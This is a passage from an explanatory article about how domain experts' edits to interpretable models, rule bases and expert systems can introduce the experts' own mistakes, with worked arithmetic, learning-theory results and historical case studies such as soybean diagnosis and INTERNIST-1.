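# When experts' corrections to a model's reasoning carry the experts' own mistakes

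## How people edit a model's reasoning and how their mistakes enter

In some predictive models and rule-based programs, an expert such as a physician or loan officer can inspect the parts that produce the outputs and edit one of them. Experts make these edits because models learn patterns from their data that look wrong to anyone who knows the field, and a good edit removes such a pattern permanently. But experts are sometimes wrong too, and a bad edit puts their error into every later output that depends on the edited part.

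*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit of this kind. A physician on the team had trained a model on the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician opened the model in GAM Changer, an editing tool the team had built, and looked at the graph of risk against body temperature. Risk rose on both sides of the normal range, as it should, but dipped between 103 and 104°F, so a child at 103.5°F received a lower risk score than one at 102°F. The physician suspected that the dip came from doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked before they treated for sepsis, and so flattened the curve. The worry was that a child might die because his temperature fell in the dip. The team planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital, where the flattened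 curve would apply to every child with a temperature in that range.

The edited curve looks the same whether or not the physician guessed right about the dip. If the guess was right, the edit removed a misleading pattern from the model. But if children at 103.5°F really are at lower risk, for a reason nobody thought of, the edit created an imported mistake, a new error that the model makes because the editor was wrong.

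The edit was easy to make because the model is a generalized additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. A feature is one input, such as a word, a laboratory value or an age. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is the risk curve of one feature, the graph of how much that feature adds to the predicted risk at each of its values. Because the curves add, raising one of them by 0.5 over some range multiplies the odds by about 1.65 for every patient in that range, whatever else is true of the patient. A child with a predicted risk of 10% moves to about 15%.

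### Where an edit can be made

Risk curves are one of seven places where people edit.

- A rule is an if-then statement, and a rule base is the collection of rules from which an expert system or alert system draws its conclusions. After pilot tests of a prescription-checking program turned up faults such as outdated laboratory results, the team behind *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* revised nine rules and added six.
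- An editor can add a feature or delete one. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, had people delete words from a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.
- A weight is the number by which a model multiplies a feature. In an experiment that *IDEA* (2026) describes, experts set the weight of factors they thought irrelevant to zero.
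- On a risk curve, an editor can flatten, smooth or raise a stretch, as the physician did with temperature.
- A concept value is an intermediate finding. A concept bottleneck model first detects named concepts in an input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur on a knee X-ray is an artifact and changes that value, which updates the predicted severity of arthritis. This is a concept correction; the technical papers call it an intervention.
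- A sign constraint is an expert's requirement that a feature or concept may push the prediction in one direction only. A lender can require, in an example from Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, that a higher ratio of debt to income never lowers the predicted risk of default. In a linear model this means forbidding a weight to be negative, or to be positive, and correct knowledge of the sign may make the model more accurate, according to *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014).
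- An internal component of a neural network, such as a single neuron, usually has no name that a domain expert would recognize. Researchers have changed what appears in generated images by manipulating particular neurons, but Wang and colleagues warn that such changes are likely to have unknown effects.

A concept correction applies to only one case. When a radiologist changes the grade of one knee, the model processes the next X-ray as it would have before. Edits to rules, features, weights, curves, signs and internal components persist until someone reverses them. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) favor persistent edits partly because people who correct one example at a time have trouble seeing errors that run through the whole model, whereas rewriting a rule repairs them everywhere. A mistake in a rewritten rule also affects every case the rule applies to.

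In an override, a person replaces the model's final output in one case without changing the model. For example, a judge might detain a defendant whom an algorithm recommended for release.

### Four sources of harm

Some mistakes come from an editor's false beliefs about the world. In a case study of unintuitive features, Qu, Arguello and Wang point out that the word "problems" in a product review predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied buyers write that they had none. An editor who follows common sense and deletes the word removes useful information. Koklev measured how much such errors harm credit models by deliberately constraining features in the wrong direction. He used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. With XGBoost, a library that builds a model from many small decision trees, constraints in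 the wrong direction lowered the AUC by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for correct constraints. A competent lender would make less severe errors than these deliberate reversals, so 8.6% is at the high end of the losses to expect.

People sometimes keep a belief even when the screen shows evidence against it. Chen and colleagues gave 14 university students ready-made rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease, and an indicator of accuracy. Most preferred to write rules that followed their own logic, although the supplied rules were more accurate.

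An editor whose beliefs are all true can still miss an edit's wider effects if their view of the model is too narrow. The sepsis model contains both body temperature and a feature for the word "fever" in the patient's complaint, and training splits their shared effect on predicted risk between them. A physician who raised the temperature curve to the full risk of a fever could therefore count the fever twice in children whose complaint mentions it. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study judged 56 words, one at a time, in a model with about 6,460 features.

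The choice of cases can also limit what an experiment shows. In the *IDEA* experiment, experts inspected 100 wrong predictions, and their edits to the model's weights corrected 38 of them. Giving the same advice to a language model as written instructions corrected 12. Editing the weights clearly worked better on these cases, but because the sample contained only errors, it couldn't show whether the edits would make correct predictions wrong.

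A slip is a failure to carry out a sound intention. Suppose a pharmacist wants an alert to fire for patients who have a drug in their bloodstream, but mistakenly includes skin creams in the list of qualifying medication routes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine malfunctions in hospital alerts and found that this kind of error in the route lists was a common cause. Slips that stop an alert from firing are hard to notice because nobody sees a missing warning, and *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that they can stay hidden for long periods.

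Finally, a correct edit can fail to help, or even do harm, because the rest of the model cannot use it. The later stages may have learned to rely on something other than the part the editor fixed. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), dermatology experts adjusted concept values 93 times, but the model's diagnosis changed only 14 times. Unlike false beliefs, narrow views and slips, which are the editor's mistakes, this problem is a defect of the model, so better editors would not fix it.

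Some edits lower a model's accuracy on purpose, and these belong to none of the four. The sepsis physician thought the lowest blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but still raised the model's risk estimate for children with very low readings because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues also showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, one of them because a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Whether that edit is a mistake depends on what the lender wants from the model, so a fall in accuracy is not enough to show that it is one.

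### Training, development and test data

To find out whether an edit helped, someone has to run the model on cases with known answers. Wu and colleagues divided their reviews into three sets. The model learns from the training set. People see the model's scores on the development set while they edit. The test set stays hidden until the editing is over and is used only to judge the final model.

The division matters because every score contains some luck. Suppose a person considers 56 edits that make no true difference, but each moves the development score up or down by chance, independently of the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the person keeps only the edits that raise the score, the expected gain is about 0.0004 per edit considered, or 0.022 in all. This gain is entirely luck and will not reappear on new cases. Human editors can cause this kind of overfitting just as learning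 algorithms can.

This seems to have happened to the 25 machine-learning practitioners in the film review experiment. Their models were scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's positive labels that are right with the share of truly positive reviews that it finds. The participants watched the average F1 on the development set rise from 0.767 to 0.807. On the test set it went from 0.774 to 0.763, a fall small enough to be chance (p = 0.230).

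Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) write in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* that once a person changes a model in response to validation results, the validation set effectively becomes another training set. The sepsis edits carried this risk because the editing tool recalculates accuracy after each change, and the physician had loaded it with data on 5,000 children from the training set. The AUC of 0.865 on separate test data is for the model before the edits.

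People can also overfit without seeing any score, by repeating the model's own estimate back to it. Daee and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that particular words mattered for predicting product ratings. Some participants first saw the model's estimate, which was 0.70 for the phrase "buy this", and they answered 0.77 on average. Much of that 0.77 is the model's 0.70 repeated. If a program treats the answer as new evidence and combines it with the 0.70 by Bayes' rule, it gets about 0.89, which is higher than either the data or the person's answer supports. Daee and colleagues corrected for this by inferring from the two numbers what the person had added, and using only that.

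This experiment is also evidence that people can help. The model had only 500 training reviews and 824 word features. Without human input, its mean squared error was 1.835 on 4,649 test reviews, which had not guided anyone's answers. The error fell to 1.744 when the program took answers from people who had seen the model's estimates at face value, and to 1.705 when it corrected them for double counting.

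### Evidence from overrides

Researchers have measured overrides, and compared human judgment with formulas more generally, for far longer than they have measured edits. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared a fixed formula or rule with clinicians and other experts working without it. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. For each judge, it compared the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again with the rate the algorithm would have produced had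 it released the same share of people. Overrides raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory experiment in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone.

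These results do not carry over directly to edits. The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used facts about defendants that the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than the weaker judges did. An editor can seldom use such knowledge. An editor who knows that one defendant has just entered treatment cannot put that fact into a weight or a curve unless the model has a feature for treatment, and even then the edit would apply to every defendant. This is a reason to expect less of edits than of the best overrides.

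Other differences favor edits. The weaker judges were inconsistent. For instance, they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. An edited model is still a formula, so it gives similar cases similar scores. An editor can also consult colleagues and test a change on past cases before it takes effect. Some edits draw on knowledge of how the data came about, which is a different skill from judging one defendant well. For example, an editor may know that asthma looks protective in records of pneumonia patients because patients with asthma received early care. But a wrong edit repeats the same error until someone finds it, whereas a wrong override affects one case and the next judge may err in the opposite direction.

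## When a correction should help: the arithmetic and the learning theory

Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree about whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. Who is more likely to be right depends on how accurate each of them is on that kind of finding. Call the model's probability of being right p and the expert's q, and assume that their errors are independent. A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The expert alone is right with probability q(1 − p), and the model alone with probability p(1 − q). In a disagreement, therefore,

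P(expert is right) = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When the two disagree, the expert is right more than half the time only if the expert's accuracy, q, is greater than the model's, p. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times, and the expert is right in 80 of those, or about 31%. If the expert's value always replaces the model's, the corrections fix 80 errors and introduce 180, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If the model is at chance (p = 0.5), the same expert disagrees with it 500 times and is right in 400 of those, or 80%.

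### Which items to correct

An expert who is worse than the model on average can still improve it. Suppose a model detects ten concepts, nine with 94.4% accuracy and one at chance (50%), for an average of 90%. An expert who is 80% accurate on all ten would raise the average to 93% by correcting only the weak concept, but lower it to 80% by correcting everything.

An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) fits this pattern. A concept bottleneck model looked at pictures of invented robots, detected seven body parts and predicted which of two types each robot was. Without corrections, it classified 84.5% of the robots correctly. A simulated expert with 80% accuracy on every body part raised this to 88.6% when allowed one correction per robot, but only to 86.6% with three and 86.0% with no limit. An expert who never erred raised it to about 92% at every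 limit. The first correction probably often concerned whether the robot had knees, which the model detected at chance, and later ones probably concerned parts that the model already detected better than the expert did.

The comparison also works case by case. If a detector gives a finding a probability of 60%, and findings with that probability are right 60% of the time, then p is 0.6 for that case, even if the detector is right 95% of the time overall. An expert with q = 0.8 should correct it. The concept must also matter to the answer, since changing one with almost no weight has almost no effect.

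The formula's weak point is its assumption that the expert and the model err independently, because an image that is hard for a model is often hard for people too. Let r be the probability that both are wrong. Then only the expert is right with probability 1 − p − r, and only the model is right with probability 1 − q − r. The difference is q − p whatever r is, so replacing every value has the same net effect as before. But r does affect how often the two disagree and how often the expert is right when they do. In the example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, r is 0.02 under independence. If it rises to 0.06, the two disagree in 180 cases per 1,000 instead of 260, and the expert is right in 22% of them instead of 31%.

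Correlation matters most when the expert sees only the items on which the model does badly. The gain then depends on the expert's accuracy on those items, which may be far below the expert's average. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model correct the concepts, with about the same overall accuracy as the simulated expert (80%). The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, but the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on knees, where the detector needed help. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains swapped too.

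Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that research on concept correction has often assumed that q equals 1. They let simulated users of a chest X-ray model and a digit-adding model enter probabilities instead of a firm yes or no. Models trained only on firm values benefited much less from such corrections, even at low levels of uncertainty. Training on uncertain values restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. Asking experts how sure they are therefore helps only if the model can use the answer.

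### When every concept has to be right

Some answers are right only if all the concepts behind them are right. If there are m concepts and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^m

A completed Sudoku board is valid only if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which makes 27 concepts. With an error rate of 1% per concept, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept, and with an error rate of 3%, 56% do. Skirzyński and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to check boards from images. About a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept at high resolution and more than half did at low resolution, although each detector was only a few percentage points less accurate at low resolution. When they required 99% accuracy on the boards that a model judged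 without human help, a standard concept bottleneck model could judge 80% of the boards at high resolution and 59% at low resolution.

A person who rechecks every concept has the same problem. Suppose the detectors are 99% accurate and the person is 98% accurate. Replacing all 27 values raises the share of boards with an error from 24% to 42%. If one detector is instead at chance and the person replaces only that value, the share falls from 61% to 25%.

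When errors cluster on the same boards, they spoil fewer boards. The share of spoiled boards can never exceed m times e, which is 27% for an error rate of 1%. In many models, a wrong concept is also less likely to change the answer than it is in a Sudoku checker. In a weighted sum, for example, a wrong concept with a small weight may not change the answer.

### Why a wrong edit can help a small model

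Persistent edits need a different calculation because they change what the model has learned from its data. Statisticians divide a model's avoidable error into bias, which remains however much data there is, and variance, which comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. A false belief adds bias, but it may also reduce variance because the model has less to estimate.

Suppose an outcome depends on a standardised feature (one with mean 0 and variance 1) whose true weight is −0.1, and the random noise in the outcome has variance 1. An expert wrongly believes that the feature is irrelevant and deletes it. Every prediction now lacks −0.1 times the feature, which adds (−0.1)² = 0.01 to the mean squared error, however many examples the model learns from. Keeping the feature would instead add about 1/n to the mean squared error, because of the error in estimating its weight from n examples.

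Keeping the feature and deleting it add the same error at about 100 examples. With 25 examples, keeping it adds 0.04, so deleting it because of the expert's false belief reduces the error by 0.03 overall. With 10,000 examples, keeping it adds 0.0001, and deleting it adds a hundred times as much. The break-even number of examples is the noise variance divided by the square of the true weight, so it is about 11 for a weight of −0.3 and 2,500 for a weight of −0.02. Editors who wrongly delete a weak feature therefore do little harm, and when the model is trained on few examples, they can wrongly delete a stronger one without making its predictions worse.

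Testing whether a belief is true is therefore different from testing whether it helps. *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression* (Wallace, 1972) makes this point about the standard F test, which checks whether a restriction on a regression's weights holds exactly. The paper develops tests of whether the restricted model comes closer to the truth on average than the unrestricted one, and a false restriction can pass them.

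Other features can reduce the error that deleting a feature adds. If they account for three quarters of the variation in the deleted feature, refitting the model adjusts their weights and reduces the permanent added error from 0.01 to 0.0025. If an editor sets the deleted feature's weight to zero without changing the others, the added error remains 0.01. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) gives an example of almost complete overlap from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. A leading team tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. The team was sure that these facts carried a signal, but they did not improve the accuracy of models already well tuned on users' ratings.

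Sign constraints follow the same logic. If the expert correctly requires the weight of −0.1 to be zero or negative, the constraint acts only when the estimate is positive by chance, and it then moves the estimate closer to the truth. This happens in 16% of samples of 100 examples and in fewer than one in 1,000 samples of 1,000, so a correct constraint cannot hurt here but rarely has any effect in larger samples. If the expert gets the sign wrong, the weight ends up at zero once there is enough data, as it did in a simulation by Skirzyński and colleagues. The wrong constraint then adds 0.01 to the error, the same as a deletion. With little data it adds somewhat more, because the estimated weight is sometimes positive by chance, and the break-even drops to about 70 examples.

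### What learning theory proves about expert constraints

The example has one feature and a known true weight. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, proved a more general result for experts who specify how a model should use its inputs, for example that the background of an image should have little influence. They considered a program that picks the model with the fewest errors on n labelled examples from among those that satisfy the expert's constraint. With high probability,

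error ≤ lowest error of any allowed model + 2R + a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the allowed models can fit random labels. A constraint rules out models, which lowers R. If it also rules out the best model, the first term rises. (The full theorem also allows for the expert having explained only some cases.) As n grows, R goes to zero with or without the constraint, so the constraint's benefit disappears, but any increase in the first term remains.

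Suppose an expert supplies a set of weights for a linear model, and the model's weight vector must lie within an angle τ of the expert's. When there are many features and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, this constraint multiplies the bound on R by about sin τ. An angle of 30 degrees halves the bound, which would take four times as many labelled examples without the constraint. The reduction is the same whether the expert's vector points in the right direction or the opposite one. A wrong constraint makes the model just as stable as a correct one, so agreement between models trained on different samples is no evidence that the expert was right.

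Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect guidance. For Yelp and YouTube comments, they used crude rules of thumb, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a good review, and their training method beat the alternatives in most of the settings they tried. In simulations with very noisy guidance, a simpler method that penalised violations did poorly, while theirs still worked well. But random noise is an easier test than an expert's false belief, which is wrong in the same direction every time.

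Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, studied rules about which answers are possible, such as the rule that if event A came after B, and B after C, then A came after C. A program can enforce such a rule at prediction time by lowering the scores of forbidden answers. They proved that some degree of enforcement reduces the model's expected error, measured by cross-entropy, if and only if the model breaks the rule more often than the true answers do. Suppose the true answer breaks an expert's rule in 2% of cases. Mild enforcement then helps a model that gives forbidden answers 5% of its probability on average, but any enforcement hurts a model that gives them 1%. As with the break-even for concepts, an imperfect rule only has to be better than the model it corrects. Strict enforcement is riskier, since it makes the model certain to be wrong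 in the 2% of cases where the rule fails.

Alternatively, a program can penalise violations during training. This too reduces complexity but adds bias, and Wang, He and colleagues showed that the bias can appear even when the rule is always true. If the most accurate available model is not the one that breaks the rule least, a penalty can lead the program to choose a less accurate model that breaks it less. Using an imperfect rule both during training and at prediction time can also make predictions worse. After training with a large enough penalty, the model breaks the rule no more often than the correct answers do, so enforcing it again at prediction time cannot help.

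*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) extends the pattern to another kind of expert knowledge, the share of each class in a group of cases. Wrong shares add a bias term to the error bound, on top of the usual sampling error.

### One wrong explanation can cost many mistakes

Another line of theory counts the mistakes a learner makes over time. In discriminative feature feedback, the learner labels each new case and justifies the label by pointing to an earlier case. When the label is wrong, a teacher gives the right one and names a feature that separates the two cases. For example, the learner calls an animal a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra, and the teacher replies that it is a horse because it has no stripes.

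Correct explanations can greatly reduce the number of mistakes a learner makes. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) describes a problem in which each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features and one of them determines the label. A learner that receives only labels can keep making mistakes forever if the cases come in an unlucky order. With explanations, it makes only one mistake, because the first explanation names the feature.

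Faulty explanations can lead to many extra mistakes. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best method makes with a faultless teacher, and suppose the teacher's feedback is faulty in at most k rounds. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that a simple method, which restarts whenever it has made more than d mistakes, makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. For some problems, no method can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. On such a problem with d = 10 and k = 5, the best method's worst case is between 53 and 65 mistakes. Each faulty round adds roughly d mistakes to the worst case. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label adds only about one, once there are many wrong labels.

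The proof shows how one labelling error can lead to d mistakes. The learner stores a case that the teacher mislabelled and later cites it as the reason for other predictions. The teacher then compares new cases with the mislabelled one, which gives the learner no useful information, but the learner cannot discover this until it has made all d mistakes. Another mislabelled case can then start the process again.

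Some problems are less fragile. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, introduced a version in which the teacher may make arbitrary errors on some cases, for problems where the cases fall into a limited number of groups with one label each. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a method that guarantees a limit on the learner's mistakes that grows in proportion to the number of teacher errors. Earlier limits grew with the square of that number. It is still an open question why teacher errors do more harm in some problems than in others.

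### Where the assumptions fail

The break-even formula requires p and q, and few organisations know them. A trial on 50 cases with the 90% model and the 80% expert would produce only about 13 disagreements, too few to measure the difference well. The formula also assumes that the expert judges each case without seeing the model's answer. An expert who has seen it may partly repeat it, which is the double counting that Daee and colleagues corrected for.

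Pukdee and colleagues assume that the cases an expert explains are a random sample of the cases the model will meet. In practice people tend to look at errors and unusual cases, as the experts in the *IDEA* experiment did, and a rule that fits those may not fit ordinary cases. Their theorem also describes a model trained under the constraint, whereas an editor often changes one part of a finished model. The theorem gives only an upper limit on error, and a constraint that lowers the limit may not lower the error itself. The mistake counts for faulty teachers are pessimistic because they are calculated for the worst possible order of cases and errors.

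The most important assumption is that future cases will resemble the training data. Experts often edit a model because they think this is false. In the pneumonia records, where early care makes asthma look protective, more data of the same kind would strengthen that pattern in the model. By the calculation above, deleting the asthma feature from a model trained on thousands of patients is a serious mistake, and a test on more patients from the same hospital would support that conclusion. But if doctors used the model to decide who gets early care, the deletion could prevent deaths.

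## Expert systems: rules written and repaired by specialists

An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying a set of rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, the rules usually came from specialists, whom programmers interviewed over weeks or months. A specialist's false belief could therefore enter the program in the original rules or through a later edit. Some teams evaluated the specialists' rules by comparing them with rules a computer had learned from examples. Others built tools that checked a specialist's repairs before they took effect.

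### Diagnosing soybean diseases

The best-known comparison took place at the University of Illinois. In *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) tried two ways of giving a program rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote down the rules that specialists said they followed, and they had a learning program find rules in cases that specialists had already diagnosed. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the system that held both rule sets.

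For the written rules, plant pathologists described how they recognize each disease and separated the significant signs from the confirmatory ones. A disease's score was 0.8 times the average match on the significant signs plus 0.2 times the average match on the confirmatory ones. For example, a field might have white mildew on the upper side of abnormal leaves in August, with normal rain and temperature. All three significant signs of powdery mildew are present. Of the two confirmatory signs, the temperature fits but the rainfall should have been below normal, so the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program put the highest-scoring disease first, listed any others within 0.2 of its score as alternatives, and ignored scores under 0.65.

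The learning program worked from 290 diagnosed cases. The team then ran both rule sets on 340 other cases.

| | Written rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diseases listed per case | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The written rules left the right disease off the list in only about 11 of the 340 cases. In about 85 others they listed it but did not rank it first. So the pathologists had mostly named the right signs, and the problem was how much each sign should count. Some of that problem may not have been the pathologists' doing, because the team had assumed the same weights, 0.8 and 0.2, for every disease.

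Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an earlier round of the same project, a 1976 study with 19 diseases, 307 cases to learn from and 376 to test on. Rules from Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialized in soybeans, diagnosed 83% of the test cases correctly. The rules learned from the 307 cases got all but one right. Jacobsen then worked hard on his own rules with the computer's help and raised their accuracy to 93%, cutting the errors from about 64 to about 26. If he studied his failures on those same 376 cases, some of the gain would not carry over to new plants. He later gave up his own rules and adopted the learned ones as his reference.

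Michie was not neutral, since his laboratory had developed a commercial program that learns rules from examples, but his explanation of the result is plausible. A master craftsman teaches an apprentice mostly through well-chosen examples and seldom by reciting rules. In tests at his laboratory in Edinburgh, the share of a skill that experts could put into words shrank quickly as the skill became more complex.

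### Were the comparisons fair to the experts?

The soybean experiment compared rules based on plant pathologists' account of their own method with rules a program learned from examples the pathologists had diagnosed. People had also chosen which signs to record in those examples. The learned rules did better, but this is little evidence that they would have outperformed a pathologist looking at a plant.

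The learned rules also had an advantage because their training and test cases came from the same collection. If the people who compiled it recorded something wrongly, the learning program could learn the error and score well on test cases that contained it. A written rule that was true of real plants would score worse on those cases.

There is some evidence that the data and the written rules did not match. Bloedorn and Edwards (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham who had tried to repeat the experiment with a public copy of the data. The experts' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but rainfall was above normal in all ten cases in her copy. A second file, from Michalski's group, had 17 cases of the disease, only one of them with low rainfall. This printed rule was probably wrong,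 perhaps because someone had reversed a sign.

For phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. Rainfall was normal or low in the ten cases in the public copy, but normal or high in the 17 cases in the second file. Edwards could not determine whether the experts or the public data were wrong. The learned rule's agreement with the public data doesn't show which, because a learned rule would agree with such data whether or not the data were correct.

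Edwards also found 144 plants that the data recorded as having normal stems and as having fallen over. She concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for yes and no. Correcting this and some smaller contradictions hardly changed how often the written rules identified the right disease (82.9% before, 83.0% after), mainly because only one rule used that sign, so this mistake can't explain the experts' poor results. Edwards also could not reproduce the published results for the written rules, even the simple ones. Her copy of the data differed from the original, so her failure does not refute the 71.8%, but the figure still depends on the original team's report.

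A comparison in banking had a closer result. Ben-David and Frank (2009), in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, obtained 390 loan cases from one of Israel's leading financial institutions. Each case had a correct grade and a grade from the institution's expert system, both on a ten-grade scale. They repeatedly trained about three dozen learning methods on nine tenths of the cases, each time testing them on the remaining tenth.

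The expert system gave exactly the right grade in 43.3% of cases, and the best learned model did so in 48.7%. Always guessing the most common grade would have been right 29.2% of the time. Twenty learned models scored higher than the expert system, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The expert system came third on Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. But when Ben-David and Frank treated the grades as numbers and measured how far each prediction was from the correct grade, seven models were significantly better than the expert system. Its average error was 0.090, and the best model's was 0.072.

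Ben-David and Frank trust the first analysis more because credit grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. However, counting exact matches also ignores the order. It treats a loan graded one step too high the same as a loan graded nine steps too high, though a lender would consider the larger error worse. The second analysis therefore deserves more weight than they give it. The sample is also small enough that the expert system's 43.3% has a margin of error of almost six points, so the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage of five points.

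This time the conditions may have favored the experts. The institution had collected the cases to test the expert system while building it, so the builders could have repaired rules that failed on these loans. Ben-David and Frank tested each learned model on loans that were not in its training data. They also left every learning method at its default settings, to imitate a user without special training. But the expert system took a couple of person-years to build, compared with a few days for the learned models.

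Other published comparisons mostly favor learning. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, found that learned models can classify more accurately than rules acquired from experts. Ben-David and Frank list several more such results, but warn that the published cases are a poor sample because companies keep good systems secret and failures rarely reach print. Learned rules seem to have usually done at least as well as experts' rules when several hundred representative cases with known answers were available. The lender had no such cases when it started. Its experts also felt more comfortable with rules they had defined themselves, which is a reason to build the system but not evidence of its accuracy.

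### Seven physicians and one disease

When a single expert writes the rules, nobody can see which ones another expert would have written differently. Researchers had a chance to find out with INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (Miller, 2010) follows the project, which began in 1971, over four decades. The project's knowledge base consists of disease profiles. Each profile lists the findings that occur in patients with the disease and gives each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it.

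In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, Giuse and colleagues (1993) asked seven board-certified internists to each write a profile of acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, working independently from the same 109 articles. All seven chose the same finding 78.6 times as often as chance would predict. Six of the seven did so 9.8 times as often, and five of the seven 1.6 times. The internists were most likely to agree unanimously on findings that most patients with the disease have. Giuse and colleagues concluded that physicians can extract such information reproducibly with suitable guidance.

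A ratio of 78.6 is compatible with only modest agreement, because seven people choosing at random would almost never all pick the same item. Suppose each internist had included 40% of the candidate findings. Chance alone would make all seven include a given finding 0.16% of the time, and 78.6 times that is 13%. If each had included 30%, the same ratio would mean unanimity on fewer than 2% of the candidates. The ratio rules out random choice, but much of a profile could still depend on who wrote it.

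The physicians' reading seems to explain part of the disagreement, since the articles an internist relied on were significantly related to how far that internist agreed with the majority. This is another form of the narrow view described in the first section, in which an editor can draw correct conclusions from the wrong part of the evidence. Even when they agree, seven physicians who read the same 109 articles will tend to repeat any mistakes in those articles.

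The QMR team had experts review new profiles written by a single author. In *Medical Knowledge Base Acquisition*, Giuse, Bankowitz and colleagues (1989) studied how the ten most recent profiles changed during this review. Profiles also went out of date after passing review. For *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base* (Giuse, Giuse and Miller, 1995), five physicians who had not helped to develop the knowledge base updated 15 profiles, and a review group settled the final versions. The process modified 16% of all entries and affected 95% of those in one profile. The physicians most often changed the recorded frequency of a finding or added a new finding, and they changed laboratory results much more than symptoms or physical signs.

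The main reason for these changes was new medical literature, so most of the old entries had probably been reasonable when they were written and became wrong later. But the sources the physicians cited went back as far as 1944, and some of that evidence must have been available to the original authors. The study also did not measure whether the updated profiles diagnose patients better. Its standard was the judgment of the review group, which could share the mistakes of the physicians it reviewed.

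### Tracing a conclusion to a rule

A disease profile or a rule base may contain thousands of entries, and a specialist who sees a wrong diagnosis has to find the entry that caused it. Randall Davis wrote a program for this, TEIRESIAS, at Stanford in the 1970s. It worked with MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics.

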